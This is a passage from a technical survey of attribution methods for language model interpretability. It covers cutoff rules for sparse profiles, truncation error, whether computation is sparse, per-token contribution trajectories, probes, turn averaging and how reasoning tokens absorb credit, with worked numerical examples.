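Keeping the top $k$ contributions is convenient because every token gets a record of the same length. It fails on token B, where ten entries account for only 5% of the logit and the choice of those ten is arbitrary. At token A, nine of the ten entries are unnecessary.

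Attribution for real behaviours can also be spread thinly over many components, as it is for token B. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a search for the components behind a model's preferences between short-term and long-term options. Even the highest-scoring components each accounted for at most a fraction of a percent of the total attribution, and the sorted scores had no gap to justify a particular cutoff. The researchers concluded that top-$k$ selection was noisy there, and that some of the selected components might be artefacts of pooling hundreds of prompt variations.

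A fixed $k$ also doesn't adjust for the number of candidates. The 10th token in a text can attend to 10 positions and the 8,000th to 8,000, so the same $k$ removes a much larger fraction of them late in the text. Rosser and colleagues hid a fact in a long input and asked the model to retrieve it. With a constant $k$, retrieval got worse towards the end of long inputs and failed on some inputs above 8,000 tokens. They suggest letting $k$ vary.

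A threshold lets the number of entries vary, but someone has to choose the cutoff, and the right one can differ by position, layer and prompt. Attention weights are the clearest case because they add up to one, so their typical size shrinks as the number of earlier tokens grows. Franco and colleagues therefore set the threshold at position $d$ to $k/d$, with $k$ between 1.5 and 2.5. A weight passes if it is about twice what each token would get if the head's attention were spread evenly. For $k = 2$, the threshold is 0.2 at position 10 and 0.002 at position 1,000. They chose this range because the distribution of the scaled weights bent at a similar place in three models, and they leave open whether it suits other settings.

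Scores also differ in scale between layers, so *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) divides each score by the average magnitude in its layer. The contributions still varied so much between cases that the researchers found no single heuristic for the cutoff and instead tried percentiles from the 90th to the 99th.

The threshold can also be tied to the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, keep an MLP neuron if its score is at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. The formula doesn't use the score's absolute value, so it drops neurons that lower those logits, however strongly. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their tracing kept 257 neurons, whose scores must add up to at least 128% of that sum. The total can exceed 100% because the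 scores include indirect effects, so when one neuron acts through another, the same effect counts toward both scores. Negative scores can also offset part of the total.

The share rule adapts to both tokens in the table, but it keeps 180 entries for token B. The length of its records varies, which makes them awkward to store and to feed into a classifier. A few large constant contributions can also use up the whole share. If a first-layer component contributes 8 at every token and all the others together have an absolute total of 1, an 80% rule keeps only the first-layer component, and the resulting profile is the same for every token. (The section on normalisation covers ways to remove such constants.) When scores include indirect effects, their total counts some effects more than once, so 90% of the total is not 90% of the logit.

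There is little direct evidence about which rule works best. *ADAG* (2026) compares two of them, but only for choosing which tokens to highlight when a language model writes a description of a group of components. The descriptions were better with a cutoff at a percentile of the scores, set as high as possible while still highlighting at least one snippet, than with a cutoff at the $k$-th highest score. Because the comparison tested readable descriptions, it is weak evidence about which rule best preserves a profile.

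It may be more useful to try several thresholds and see what changes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two to three. It changed the transfer score, which measures how well a circuit found on one group of inputs works on another, by at most 5.5 percentage points. A count like "this behaviour uses 300 connections" therefore means little without the threshold, but conclusions about what the circuit does can depend less on the threshold than its size does.

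### Truncation error

It seems natural that a longer profile should reproduce the logit better. With signed contributions it may not. The worked example has a total of 2.6, and keeping the largest entries one at a time gives

- one entry: 1.8, which is 0.8 too low
- two entries: 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8, which is 0.2 too high
- three entries: 1.8 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 2.2, which is 0.4 too low
- all four: 2.6.

The third entry doubles the error because the two smallest contributions, −0.6 and 0.4, had nearly cancelled while both were missing. What does shrink with every added entry is the worst case. If $D$ is the set of dropped components and $c_i$ the contribution of component $i$, then

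$$\Big|\sum_{i \in D} c_i\Big| \le \sum_{i \in D} |c_i|.$$

With two entries the bound is 1.0 and the actual error 0.2. With three, the bound and the error are both 0.4.

A share rule that keeps a fraction $q$ of the absolute total has an error of at most $1-q$ times that total. But the absolute total can be much larger than the logit. If a token has positive contributions of 21 and negative ones of −19, its logit is 2 and its absolute total is 40. A profile that keeps 90% of the total can then be off by 4, which is twice the logit. In the worked example, the top three entries account for 3.4 of the absolute total of 3.8, or 89.5%, so a 90% rule would keep all four entries.

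Storing the sum of the dropped entries alongside the kept ones makes the total recoverable and takes two more bytes per token. For the two-entry profile, the dropped entries sum to −0.2, so the total is 2.8 − 0.2 = 2.6. The smallest kept value also bounds the missing contributions, because under top $k$ none of them can exceed it in size. A component absent from the two-entry profile therefore contributed somewhere between −1.0 and 1.0, not necessarily zero.

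This analysis holds the terms of the sum fixed, so, as with single components, it doesn't predict the logit the model would produce if the dropped components were removed.

### Is the computation sparse, or only the record?

A top-20 profile always has 20 entries, so its shortness is not evidence that the model used few parts. To test whether it did, researchers keep a small set of parts, disable the rest, and check whether this preserves the output. The answers so far range from a couple of hundred neurons to a large part of the network. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers tried to preserve different things and counted different units.

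Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should assign a higher logit to "are" than to "is", and they measured the difference between the two logits. They scored MLP neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, kept the $k$ highest-scoring neurons, and set all others to their average activation. On held-out sentences, keeping about 200 neurons preserved the logit difference almost perfectly. Disabling those 200 and leaving the others intact almost eliminated it.

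When Arora and colleagues used the entries of the MLPs' output vectors as units instead of the neurons' activations, they needed circuits about 100 times larger. They hypothesize that the MLP encourages meaningful quantities to line up with individual neurons because it applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, and that nothing similar happens to the entries of the output. The computation was the same in both cases, but it looked denser when described in less suitable units.

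Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as small as circuits made of neurons. This weakens one argument for training an autoencoder first, at least on this task.

The connections between neurons were much less sparse, so even a short list of important neurons can need a long account of how they interact. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, with up to 500,000 possible connections among them, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the effect. For the Dallas question, they hand-picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions from the 257, and they say that reasonably comprehensive circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

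Agreement is also a favourable case because it is a choice between two words, and because setting the other neurons to their average keeps much of what all the sentences have in common. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Sparse or Dense?*, using 13 models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They tried to preserve the probabilities of all possible next tokens on ordinary Wikipedia text, and set whatever they removed to zero. They measured the damage by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities.

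Their units were connections, such as the vector that a head moves from one source position to one target position. They worked backward from the final state, as Ferrando and Voita do, but used the same measure of length to keep every connection whose vector was longer than a threshold. The error fell roughly linearly as they kept more connections. In OLMo2-7B, keeping 30% of the connections reproduced at most the top 20% of the probability mass, which is typically enough to get the most likely token right but little else. They concluded in February 2026 that language models generally compute densely.

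By May the same group had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. Kervadec and colleagues now scored each connection by dividing its vector's length by the total length of all the vectors arriving at the same place, then repeatedly added the highest-scoring connection available until they reached a fixed budget. On ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, 0.1% of the connections was enough to recover the most likely token, and 1% recovered 40–60% of the probability mass. Recovering more of it took roughly ten times as many connections. The paper calls this "pervasive sparsity".

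The two papers also differ in their models and input lengths, but the selection rule probably explains most of the change. If the vectors in some layers are generally longer than in others, a single raw threshold fills a small budget with connections from those layers and leaves out necessary ones elsewhere. The May result deserves more weight because finding a small set that works shows that a small set is enough, while failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. The February paper notes that a better search could lower its density estimates. Both results are only upper limits on how many connections the models need.

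For the 100-token input with 5,022,103 connections, 0.1% is still about 5,000 connections, spread over many layers and positions. These are not entries in a single attribution profile, so the number does not directly give a value of $k$, but it suggests that 20 direct contributions are unlikely to describe everything behind a prediction. Kervadec and colleagues also found that random pairs of inputs shared about half of the components in this core. Much of the core is presumably general-purpose and would do little to explain any particular token.

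The models tended to use more connections when they were less certain of the next token and when the most likely token was a rare word. The correlation with uncertainty was modest, averaging 0.22 over the models. It still suggests a weakness of top $k$, because a fixed cutoff will tend to omit more at tokens where the model is uncertain, and those are where one might most want to know what it was doing.

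Rosser and colleagues' results look more dramatic. They ran their pruning method on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems written by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each text, they searched for the smallest $k$ at which the model still produced the same next two tokens. At lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, they could discard 97–99% of the links between tokens.

Requiring only two tokens to match is a weak test. Rosser and colleagues defend it with an experiment in which a $k$ large enough to match two tokens typically recovered the entire output. But they make no causal claims for the method, and it leaves the MLPs and the residual connections unchanged. Keeping 1% of the pairs also leaves more than the percentage suggests. A head has about 50 million pairs of positions in a 10,000-token text, so the remaining 1% still averages 50 earlier tokens for each target.

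### Making a model sparser by training it

If a model's computation is too spread out for a short profile, one can train the model further to make it sparser. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every attention link that either leaves the link unchanged or sets it to zero. They then continue training with a penalty on the number of open gates, which they adjust automatically to keep the model's prediction loss near a target. The target was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from an original loss of 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, up from 2.25. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B used 0.44%.

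At GPT-2's training length of 64 tokens, 0.22% is less than one link for every seven target positions in a head. Even $k = 1$ would keep too many links, which is one reason Draye and colleagues reject a fixed $k$ for this purpose.

To test whether explanations became shorter, they took ten attribution graphs and identified the attention links that carried each edge between learned features. They then used the share rule as a measure, sorting the links by contribution and counting how many it took to reach 90% of the total. The sparse GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer links between positions than the original, and 3.4 times fewer heads. On a task of copying a letter sequence, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original.

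*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar gain from a different form of extra training. Over 96 runs, the trained models needed a median of 5.2 times fewer connections to recover 90% of their accuracy than the untouched models, for which the count came from the best of several search methods. The gain ranged from 14.2 times for the name task to 1.7 times for completing Python documentation.

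These results show that a model can predict about as well with far fewer connections. The original GPT-2 spread its attention over many more connections, and retraining concentrated its computation in fewer of them. A short profile from the retrained model therefore describes only that model. Using it to explain a response from the original model would require a separate argument that both models reach the answer in the same way.

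### Entries near the cutoff

Every cutoff rule treats two almost equal contributions differently if they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measures how much this matters inside sparse autoencoders that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features. Most of the measurements use the small model Pythia-70M, where the autoencoder keeps 16 of 32,768 features at each position. A feature's margin is how far its score would have to move for the feature to enter or leave the selection.

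Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the top three scores are 5.00, 1.01 and 1.00. If the third score rises to 1.02, that feature's recorded value jumps from 0 to 1.02 and the second feature's falls from 1.01 to 0, although no score moved by more than 0.02.

When Li set one feature to zero at one layer, the selection at the next layer changed in 74–89% of cases across five pairs of public autoencoders. When it did, features entering or leaving the selection accounted for 73–84% of the recorded change (measured by squared size). An ordinary attribution graph assumes that the selection stays the same, so it misses the effect of features entering or leaving. On the main Pythia-70M pair, its predictions of the new feature values had a median relative error of 0.739, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. When Li added the predicted changes to all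 the scores and selected again, the error fell to 0.121.

A graph that selects again can predict the model's output less accurately than one that doesn't. Li wrote the values predicted by each kind of graph back into the model and compared the resulting change in its subject-verb preference with the true change. The ordinary graph was off by 0.146 logits on average and the reselected one by 0.285, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change. When one feature replaces another in the selection, the autoencoder's reconstruction changes by more than the model's own activation does, and an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test kept the reconstruction error at its old value, so the excess remained. The test covered one task and one pair of autoencoders, but it suggests that many of the jumps come from the method of recording and not from the model.

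A comparison with a ReLU autoencoder supports this. It keeps every feature with a positive score, so features enter and leave at a value of zero. Setting one feature to zero still switched at least one other feature on or off in 69% of cases, but those features accounted for only 5% of the recorded change. The large jumps come from a cutoff well above zero, which top-$k$ profiles also have.

The cutoff also makes separately trained autoencoders look less alike than they are. Li trained several on the same model from different random starts, then tried to rebuild one autoencoder's graph from combinations of another's features. This recovered 85% of the graph using all of the second autoencoder's features, but 47% using only the selected ones. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff closed 73% of that gap, while adding back a random 10% closed 11%.

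Li studied selection among learned features. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurements on truncated lists of contributions from heads and MLPs, but the same arithmetic applies. If the smallest value kept in a profile is 0.100, a head whose contribution slips from 0.101 at one token to 0.099 at the next will seem to drop to zero. One safeguard is to store more entries than the analysis needs, perhaps 30 for a comparison of the top 20, so that a component just below the cutoff still has a recorded value.

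## Following contributions through a response

A trajectory lists a component's contribution at every token of a response, in order. If $c_i(t)$ is the contribution of component $i$ to the logit of the token the model picked at position $t$ of the response, then the component's trajectory over $T$ tokens is $c_i(1), c_i(2), \dots, c_i(T)$. The trajectories of all components form a table with a row for each component and a column for each token, and each column is one attribution profile.

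Sparse profiles leave most of that table blank, so someone who wants to follow particular components should store their values at every token, whether or not they reach the top 20.

The entries of a depth trajectory, which goes up the layers at one token, all concern the same logit, and together with the embedding's contribution they add up to it. The entries of a trajectory through the response concern a different logit at each step:

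$$c_i(t) = \frac{w_{y_t} \cdot u_i(t)}{\rho_t},$$

where $y_t$ is the token the model picked, $u_i(t)$ the vector that the component added, and $\rho_t$ the divisor. All three change from token to token. Suppose a head adds the vector (2, 1) at two successive positions, and the divisor is 1 both times. If the first token's output vector is (1, 0) and the second's is (0, 1), the head contributes 2 and then 1. Its trajectory falls by half although its output was identical. One could score the same pair of candidate tokens at every position to avoid this, but at most positions the model would not have been about to write either of them.

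### What an average leaves out

The most common alternative to a trajectory is a pooled average, which gives one number per component for the whole response. Suppose a head that copies names from the prompt contributes 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0 at the four tokens of one response, and 0.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 in another. Both averages are 0.4, because an average doesn't depend on order. But the model relied on the prompt early in the first response and late in the second, so straight lines fitted to the two trajectories have slopes of −0.28 and +0.28 per token.

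Pooling can also hide a component completely. A head that contributes +1 to half the tokens and −1 to the other half has an average of zero, the same as a head that contributes nothing. Storing the average absolute value alongside the signed average distinguishes the two cases, but neither average records the order of the contributions.

### Summary statistics

Trajectories have different lengths, so comparing them across many responses usually means reducing each trajectory to a few numbers. For example, a head's contributions to ten successive tokens might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1.

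| Statistic | Value here | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Level (the mean) | 0.35 | How much the head contributed overall |
| Slope of the best-fitting line | −0.02 per token | A gradual rise or fall |
| Peak | 0.9, at token 4 | A short burst, and when it happened |
| Dwell time (longest run above 0.5) | 3 tokens | Sustained use |
| Crossing rate | 4 of 9 steps cross the mean | Switching on and off |
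| Mean absolute step | 0.31 | Abrupt changes |

The peak and the dwell time reflect the burst at tokens 3–5, but the slope is nearly zero and on its own would suggest that little happened. The dwell time depends on the chosen level, and would be two tokens at a level of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) use a longer list of this kind in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, on a different series described below. They also compare the three thirds of a model's reasoning, measure how much the series fluctuates where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins, and record how far the series falls from its earlier peak.

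Two further statistics compare whole profiles. The first is the distance between neighbouring profiles,

$$d(t) = \sum_i |c_i(t+1) - c_i(t)|,$$

and the second is the overlap of their top entries, usually the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components on both lists by the number on either. Two top-20 lists with ten components in common have an index of 10/30, or 0.33. If every contribution doubles, the distance is large but the lists stay the same. If one set of components hands over to another, the overlap falls. The overlap ignores sign and size, and it is sensitive to components that hover around the cutoff.

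Computing the six statistics in the table for each of a model's 1,189 components gives 7,134 numbers per response. In a comparison of a few hundred responses, some of these numbers will separate any two groups by chance.

### How profiles change from token to token

Few studies have measured how attribution develops over a response. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) report some measurements in an appendix to *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*. They sampled answers from Qwen3-4B to questions that have several valid readings, and scored the transcoder features that were active in the prompt. A feature's score for a generated token is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the difference between that token's logit and the average logit over the vocabulary. Each generated token therefore has a vector with one entry for every feature at every prompt position.

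The total size of that vector (the sum of its absolute values) was largest at the first one or two generated tokens and then declined smoothly. At position 31 it was still more than half its peak, so the prompt continued to have a measurable direct influence on the later tokens.

The set of prompt features that mattered changed much faster. Cho and colleagues compared the top 100 features at pairs of positions in the same answer, and used pairs from different answers to the same prompt as a baseline. Neighbouring tokens shared many features, but the overlap fell to the baseline at a gap of roughly ten tokens. When similarity was measured by the distance between the vectors, pairs from the same answer remained more alike than baseline pairs up to a gap of about 13 tokens.

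The third measurement also counts features at the tokens the model had already written. The prompt accounted for most of the total at early and middle positions. The generated text's share equaled the prompt's at around position 25, and by position 30 the split was about 45% prompt to 55% generated text. This run was small, with 40 files of sampled answers and at most 512 features per graph. It also stopped at 32 tokens, so we can't tell from it where the split would settle in a response of several thousand.

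### What this means for pooling

Cho and colleagues average the vectors over all generated tokens before clustering the answers, for good reason. Changing a feature shifts a response's average logit by exactly the average of the shifts it causes in the individual logits. The averaged vector is therefore a reasonable estimate of which prompt features raised or lowered the answer's logits overall, even if each feature acted at only a few tokens. In their steering tests, the averaged vector also shifted the logits more than a vector from a single token did.

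If the size of the vectors falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 over a response, the first half supplies 58% of the total, so the average gives more weight to the earlier tokens. Positions resemble each other only within about ten tokens, so even a 20-token average mixes fairly different patterns. A compromise would be to average within windows of around ten tokens and keep the windows in order, which would turn a 200-token response into 20 profiles. The best window length presumably depends on the model and the task.

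Changing the window wouldn't add the missing sources. A vector that covers only prompt features leaves out more than half of the total by position 30. This omission is less serious in the main clustering runs than it would be for a long chain of reasoning, because those runs capped answers at 20 tokens, where the prompt still dominates.

### Norms and probe scores

Some researchers follow quantities that are cheaper to record than contributions. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, store one number per attention head at each generation step, the length of the head's output:

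$$a_h(t) = \Big\lVert \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, x_s W_V \Big\rVert_2.$$

Measuring a length for each attention head at every token requires neither a backward pass nor a target token. The method rescales each head's series of lengths to mean zero and variance one, then takes the heads in pairs. For each pair, it estimates how much the two lengths at one token reveal about the two lengths at the next, and separates the information that either head would provide alone from the information that appears only when both are considered together. In Qwen3-8B-Base, working on school mathematics problems, the heads that leaned towards joint information were concentrated in the middle layers. Removing heads of that kind from Gemma3-12B-IT reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did.

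The lengths therefore carry information about what matters for the task, but they are not attributions. Like a neuron's activation, a head output of a given length can raise a token's logit, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on its direction. The formula also leaves out the head's output matrix $W_O$, so it doesn't give the length of the vector that reaches the residual stream. Rescaling removes differences in overall length between heads, so a head with consistently long outputs looks the same as one with short outputs that vary in the same pattern.

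Zhang and colleagues add a layer's attention and MLP outputs to get the whole layer's update to the residual stream, then compare the directions of these updates at different depths. Outer layers tended to push the stream further in directions it already had, whereas middle layers added vectors that were closer to perpendicular to the stream or opposed to it. These comparisons keep the updates' directions but, again, don't relate them to a target token.

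A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal states. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful content and mathematical errors, and ran them after every token of the prompt and the model's written reasoning. The resulting sequence of probabilities, such as 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, is a probe trajectory.

How the probe combines tokens has a large effect on the shape of this trajectory. They tried three readouts:

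- The state at the latest token alone. The probability then moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next and swung between extremes.
- The average over all tokens so far. This is smooth, but it responds less and less, since the 1,000th token can change the average by only a thousandth of its difference from it.
- The highest value so far in each dimension of the probe's internal representation. This was stable, and the final probability could still go up or down.

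For predicting harmful responses, the first readout had a mean AUROC of 72.0%, the second 91.3% and the third 92.5%. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50%.) Smoothing evidently helps prediction, but it affects the summary statistics. A low crossing rate late in a running average may just mean that the average changes slowly by then. Contributions don't need smoothing, and it seems safer to compute their statistics before applying any.

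The most informative statistics also differed by task. For harm they described where the series settled, and for mathematical errors how much it fluctuated.

A probe trajectory shows that a classifier could recover a property from the model's states at a given token. It isn't an attribution either, because it doesn't divide an output score among the parts of the model. The model might not use the property at all when it picks the next token. If a probe is linear and reads one token's state, replacing $w_v$ with the probe's direction splits its score among components. The probes here are nonlinear, so their scores don't split exactly.

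### Averaging over a turn

A coarser unit of time makes long conversations manageable. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the residual stream over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the model, and train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the average:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} x_t,$$

where $T$ is the set of positions in the turn. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and an autoencoder with 32,768 features, of which about 128 are active at once. A 351-token message has about 45,000 active features at one layer if we record each token separately, and about 128 if we record the turn. Attribution graphs shrink in the same way, because they need nodes for each turn instead of for each token.

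Der and colleagues compare averaging the states over a turn to a low-pass filter. Topic and tone affect the states at many positions, so they survive averaging, while details of particular words largely cancel. One of their examples is the incorrect answer "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95". The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to puzzles about digits. The top features of an ordinary autoencoder, summed over the tokens, covered digits and arithmetic but not the mistake. They chose such examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, so the examples don't show how often it occurs.

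The turn-averaged autoencoder rebuilds turn averages well but loses token-level detail. On turn averages, its normalised error was 0.097, compared with 0.355 for the ordinary autoencoder. On individual tokens, its error was 1.799, worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero, while the ordinary autoencoder's was 0.162. A nested version trains half of its features to rebuild the average and the full set to rebuild each token. Its errors were close to the better result on each task, at 0.116 for turn averages and 0.167 for tokens.

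Averaging the states before extracting features can give a different result from averaging the features afterwards. Suppose a feature's value is its input minus 1, or 0 if the result is negative. Over ten tokens, its input is 3 once and 0 otherwise. If we extract the feature at each token, its value is 2 once and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.2. If we average the states first, the input is 0.3 and the feature's value is 0. Turn-averaged states are therefore a poor choice for detecting a brief event in a long response.

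They also lose the order of events within a turn, although each state depends on the text before it and so may carry some of that information. The method works on any span, so applying it to successive paragraphs would give a short trajectory.

### When an output becomes an input

Each token in a response is both an output and part of the input for every later token, so we can ask where a token came from in more than one way. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". For the token "noir", the words "Le chien est" are good evidence that an adjective comes next, and a method that scores all earlier tokens will credit them. But someone who wants to know which English word accounts for "noir" expects the answer "black".

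Nguyen measured the size of this effect in OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 factual questions, with answers of at most 16 tokens. This time, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the token embeddings. On average, 29% of the absolute attribution went to the part of the answer already written, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt and 36% to chat-formatting tokens, many of which carry no content. Reading the 29% as evidence that the prompt mattered little would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

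One alternative is to hold the generated words fixed, so that they stay in the input but cannot receive credit. This also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, which had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original ranking and an average overlap of 56% between the top five lists. The new scores show which prompt tokens supported the current token given what the model had already written, but they still leave out how the prompt contributed to those earlier words.

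### Reasoning tokens absorb the credit

The problem is much larger in models that write long reasoning before they answer. Suppose a prompt gives a price of 6 and a quantity of 7, the reasoning includes "6 × 7 = 42", and the answer is "42". The model can copy the answer from its reasoning, so most of the credit for the final step correctly goes to the reasoning. But the backward pass ends at the embedding of that earlier "42", which is the same vector regardless of why the model wrote it.

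Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, tested this on a retrieval task in which Qwen-3 8B had to find several facts scattered through a long text. They used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of the credit assigned to it rose from about 80% to over 90%. The proportion of input tokens holding the needed facts that ranked in the top 10% of input tokens by credit dropped from 26% to below 10% when the model reasoned first, although it answered correctly either way. So the reasoning reduced the total credit for the prompt and also made the ranking within the prompt less accurate.

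These shares aren't directly comparable with Nguyen's 29% or Cho and colleagues' 55% because the models and methods differ. But the results from Pan and colleagues and from Cho and colleagues both suggest that the model's own text takes a larger share as a response gets longer.

A simple approach is to explain the whole generated span instead of the final answer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) does this by summing an input token's scores over all the target tokens, which takes compute roughly proportional to their number. The sum includes the prompt's influence on each reasoning step, but it gives a false start as much weight as the step that led to the answer.

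Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, weights the steps by their relevance:

1. Attribute the answer to all earlier tokens, and scale the scores to add up to one.
2. Take the reasoning tokens as a new target, each weighted by its score from the first step, and attribute this target to the tokens before them.
3. Multiply the prompt's new scores by the share of credit that the reasoning received in the first step, and add them to the prompt's original scores.

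In the multiplication example, suppose the first step assigns 0.1 of the credit to the prompt and 0.9 to the reasoning. If the second step passes 0.6 of the reasoning's credit to the prompt, the prompt's total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. The other 0.36 remains with the reasoning, and further rounds could pass it back. Pan and colleagues found that one extra round was enough in their experiments.

FlashTrace adds up the target vectors over the whole span and applies Ferrando and Voita's proximity rule to the sum, because going through the reasoning one token at a time would be slow. A head moves the same vector from a source token to every target, scaled by the attention weight, so the method computes that vector once and multiplies it by the total weight. For a target span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative.

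On a task that requires following variables through a chain of assignments, FlashTrace placed 51–76% of the relevant input tokens in the top tenth by score, while no other method placed more than about 25% there. But when the model had to retrieve eight items from a long text, FlashTrace placed less than 8% there, about the same as AttnLRP. The test on competition mathematics measured how fast the output's probability fell as high-scoring tokens were removed, and FlashTrace did only slightly better than Ferrando and Voita's method (0.348 against 0.354, lower being better).

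The method gains speed by summing over the span, but this is another form of pooling. If a prompt token pushes two reasoning states in opposite directions, its effects cancel before the method scores them. The result also doesn't show where in the reasoning the prompt mattered. The proximity rule doesn't refer to a particular output token, so Pan and colleagues say the scores measure how much information reached the span, not direct causal effects.

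*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that process images and text. It starts from a table of direct attributions between every pair of tokens, then sums over all the paths from a source to a target. With the numbers above, the direct path gives 0.1 and the path through the reasoning gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the total is again 0.64 if longer paths are not discounted. The full table keeps the intermediate tokens separate, so it shows which reasoning steps the attribution passes through, but its size grows with the square of the number of tokens.

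Sometimes the goal is to explain an answer in terms of the model's reasoning. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines "thought attribution" as tracing a final response back to the thoughts that came before it. For that purpose, the large share of credit assigned to the reasoning is the result, not a defect.

### Stating what the scores explain

Because the same response supports several valid attributions, Nguyen argues that authors should state five things about any set of scores. For a trajectory, the five would be the following.

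- The score being divided up, such as a logit or a log-probability. This matters more than it might seem. In Nguyen's tests, the rankings of prompt tokens for the logit and the log-probability of the same generated token had a correlation of only 0.57.
- What stays fixed. For direct contributions this is the final divisor, and for other methods it may include the attention weights or the text already generated. OLMoE also sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. When integrated gradients let that selection vary along its path, the scores typically missed the true change in the logit by 47% at 200 steps. Fixing the selection reduced the gap to 17%.
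- The output to be explained, whether a single token, each token in turn or a whole span.
- The process that generated the response. Most language models write from left to right, but diffusion language models refine a whole sequence over several rounds, so "the next token" may not exist.
- What can receive credit: components, learned features, prompt tokens, generated tokens or some combination.

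Nguyen doesn't prescribe a choice because the right one depends on the question. Two trajectories are comparable only if they agree on all five. For example, if the prompt's contribution falls over a response, the model may have stopped using the prompt, or the prompt may now be influencing the output through the generated text. Direct scores can't distinguish these explanations, but tracing credit back through the generated tokens offers a way to investigate the second.

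## How normalisation changes the result

Raw contributions depend partly on the output score, the size of the residual stream and the length of the response. These have little to do with which components the model used. Rescaling can remove their influence and make profiles easier to compare, but it also discards information and can change which of two profiles is more similar to a third.

### Which score to divide up

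The direct contributions in the earlier examples were shares of a single logit. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a component that adds 2 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even though its direct contribution to each logit is 2. If the aim is to explain why the model predicted one token over the others, that component's contribution should be zero.

To avoid crediting a component for raising every logit equally, one can subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, subtract the logit of one rival token, or use the log-probability. These scores can differ for other components. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Alice", "Bob" and "the", with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and we want to explain "Alice". Component A adds 2 to every logit. Component B adds 3 to "Alice" alone. Component C adds 2 to both names and subtracts 1 from "the".

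| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Alice" | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Logit minus the vocabulary mean | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Logit minus the logit of "Bob" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Log-probability | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The last row uses the gradient of the log-probability, which gives a component the score

$$c_y - \sum_v p_v\, c_v,$$

where $c_v$ is its contribution to the logit of token $v$ and $y$ is the token to explain. This also subtracts an average over the vocabulary, but it weights each token by its probability. C gets only 0.3 because most of what distinguishes it from A is that it lowers a token the model was unlikely to pick. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of such tokens, and the plain mean gives each of them as much weight as the main rival.

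Cho and colleagues subtract the vocabulary mean. *ADAG* traces back from the sum of the five highest logits, so in a larger vocabulary a component like A would score 10 and one like B would score 3. It also records the contribution to each of the five logits separately, so a user could still subtract the average contribution afterwards.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that the difference between two logits equals the log-odds between the two tokens. This makes it a natural score for studying why the model preferred "Alice" to "Bob". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) broadly recommends it but warns that it can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell. A component that lowers the logit of "Bob" by 3 gets the same score as B, although part of the probability that "Bob" loses goes to "the".

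Log-probability contributions shrink as the model becomes more confident. If the probability of "Alice" were 0.99, B's score would be 3 − 0.99 × 3 = 0.03, although B would still add 3 to the logit. A trajectory of these scores therefore partly reflects the model's uncertainty at each token.

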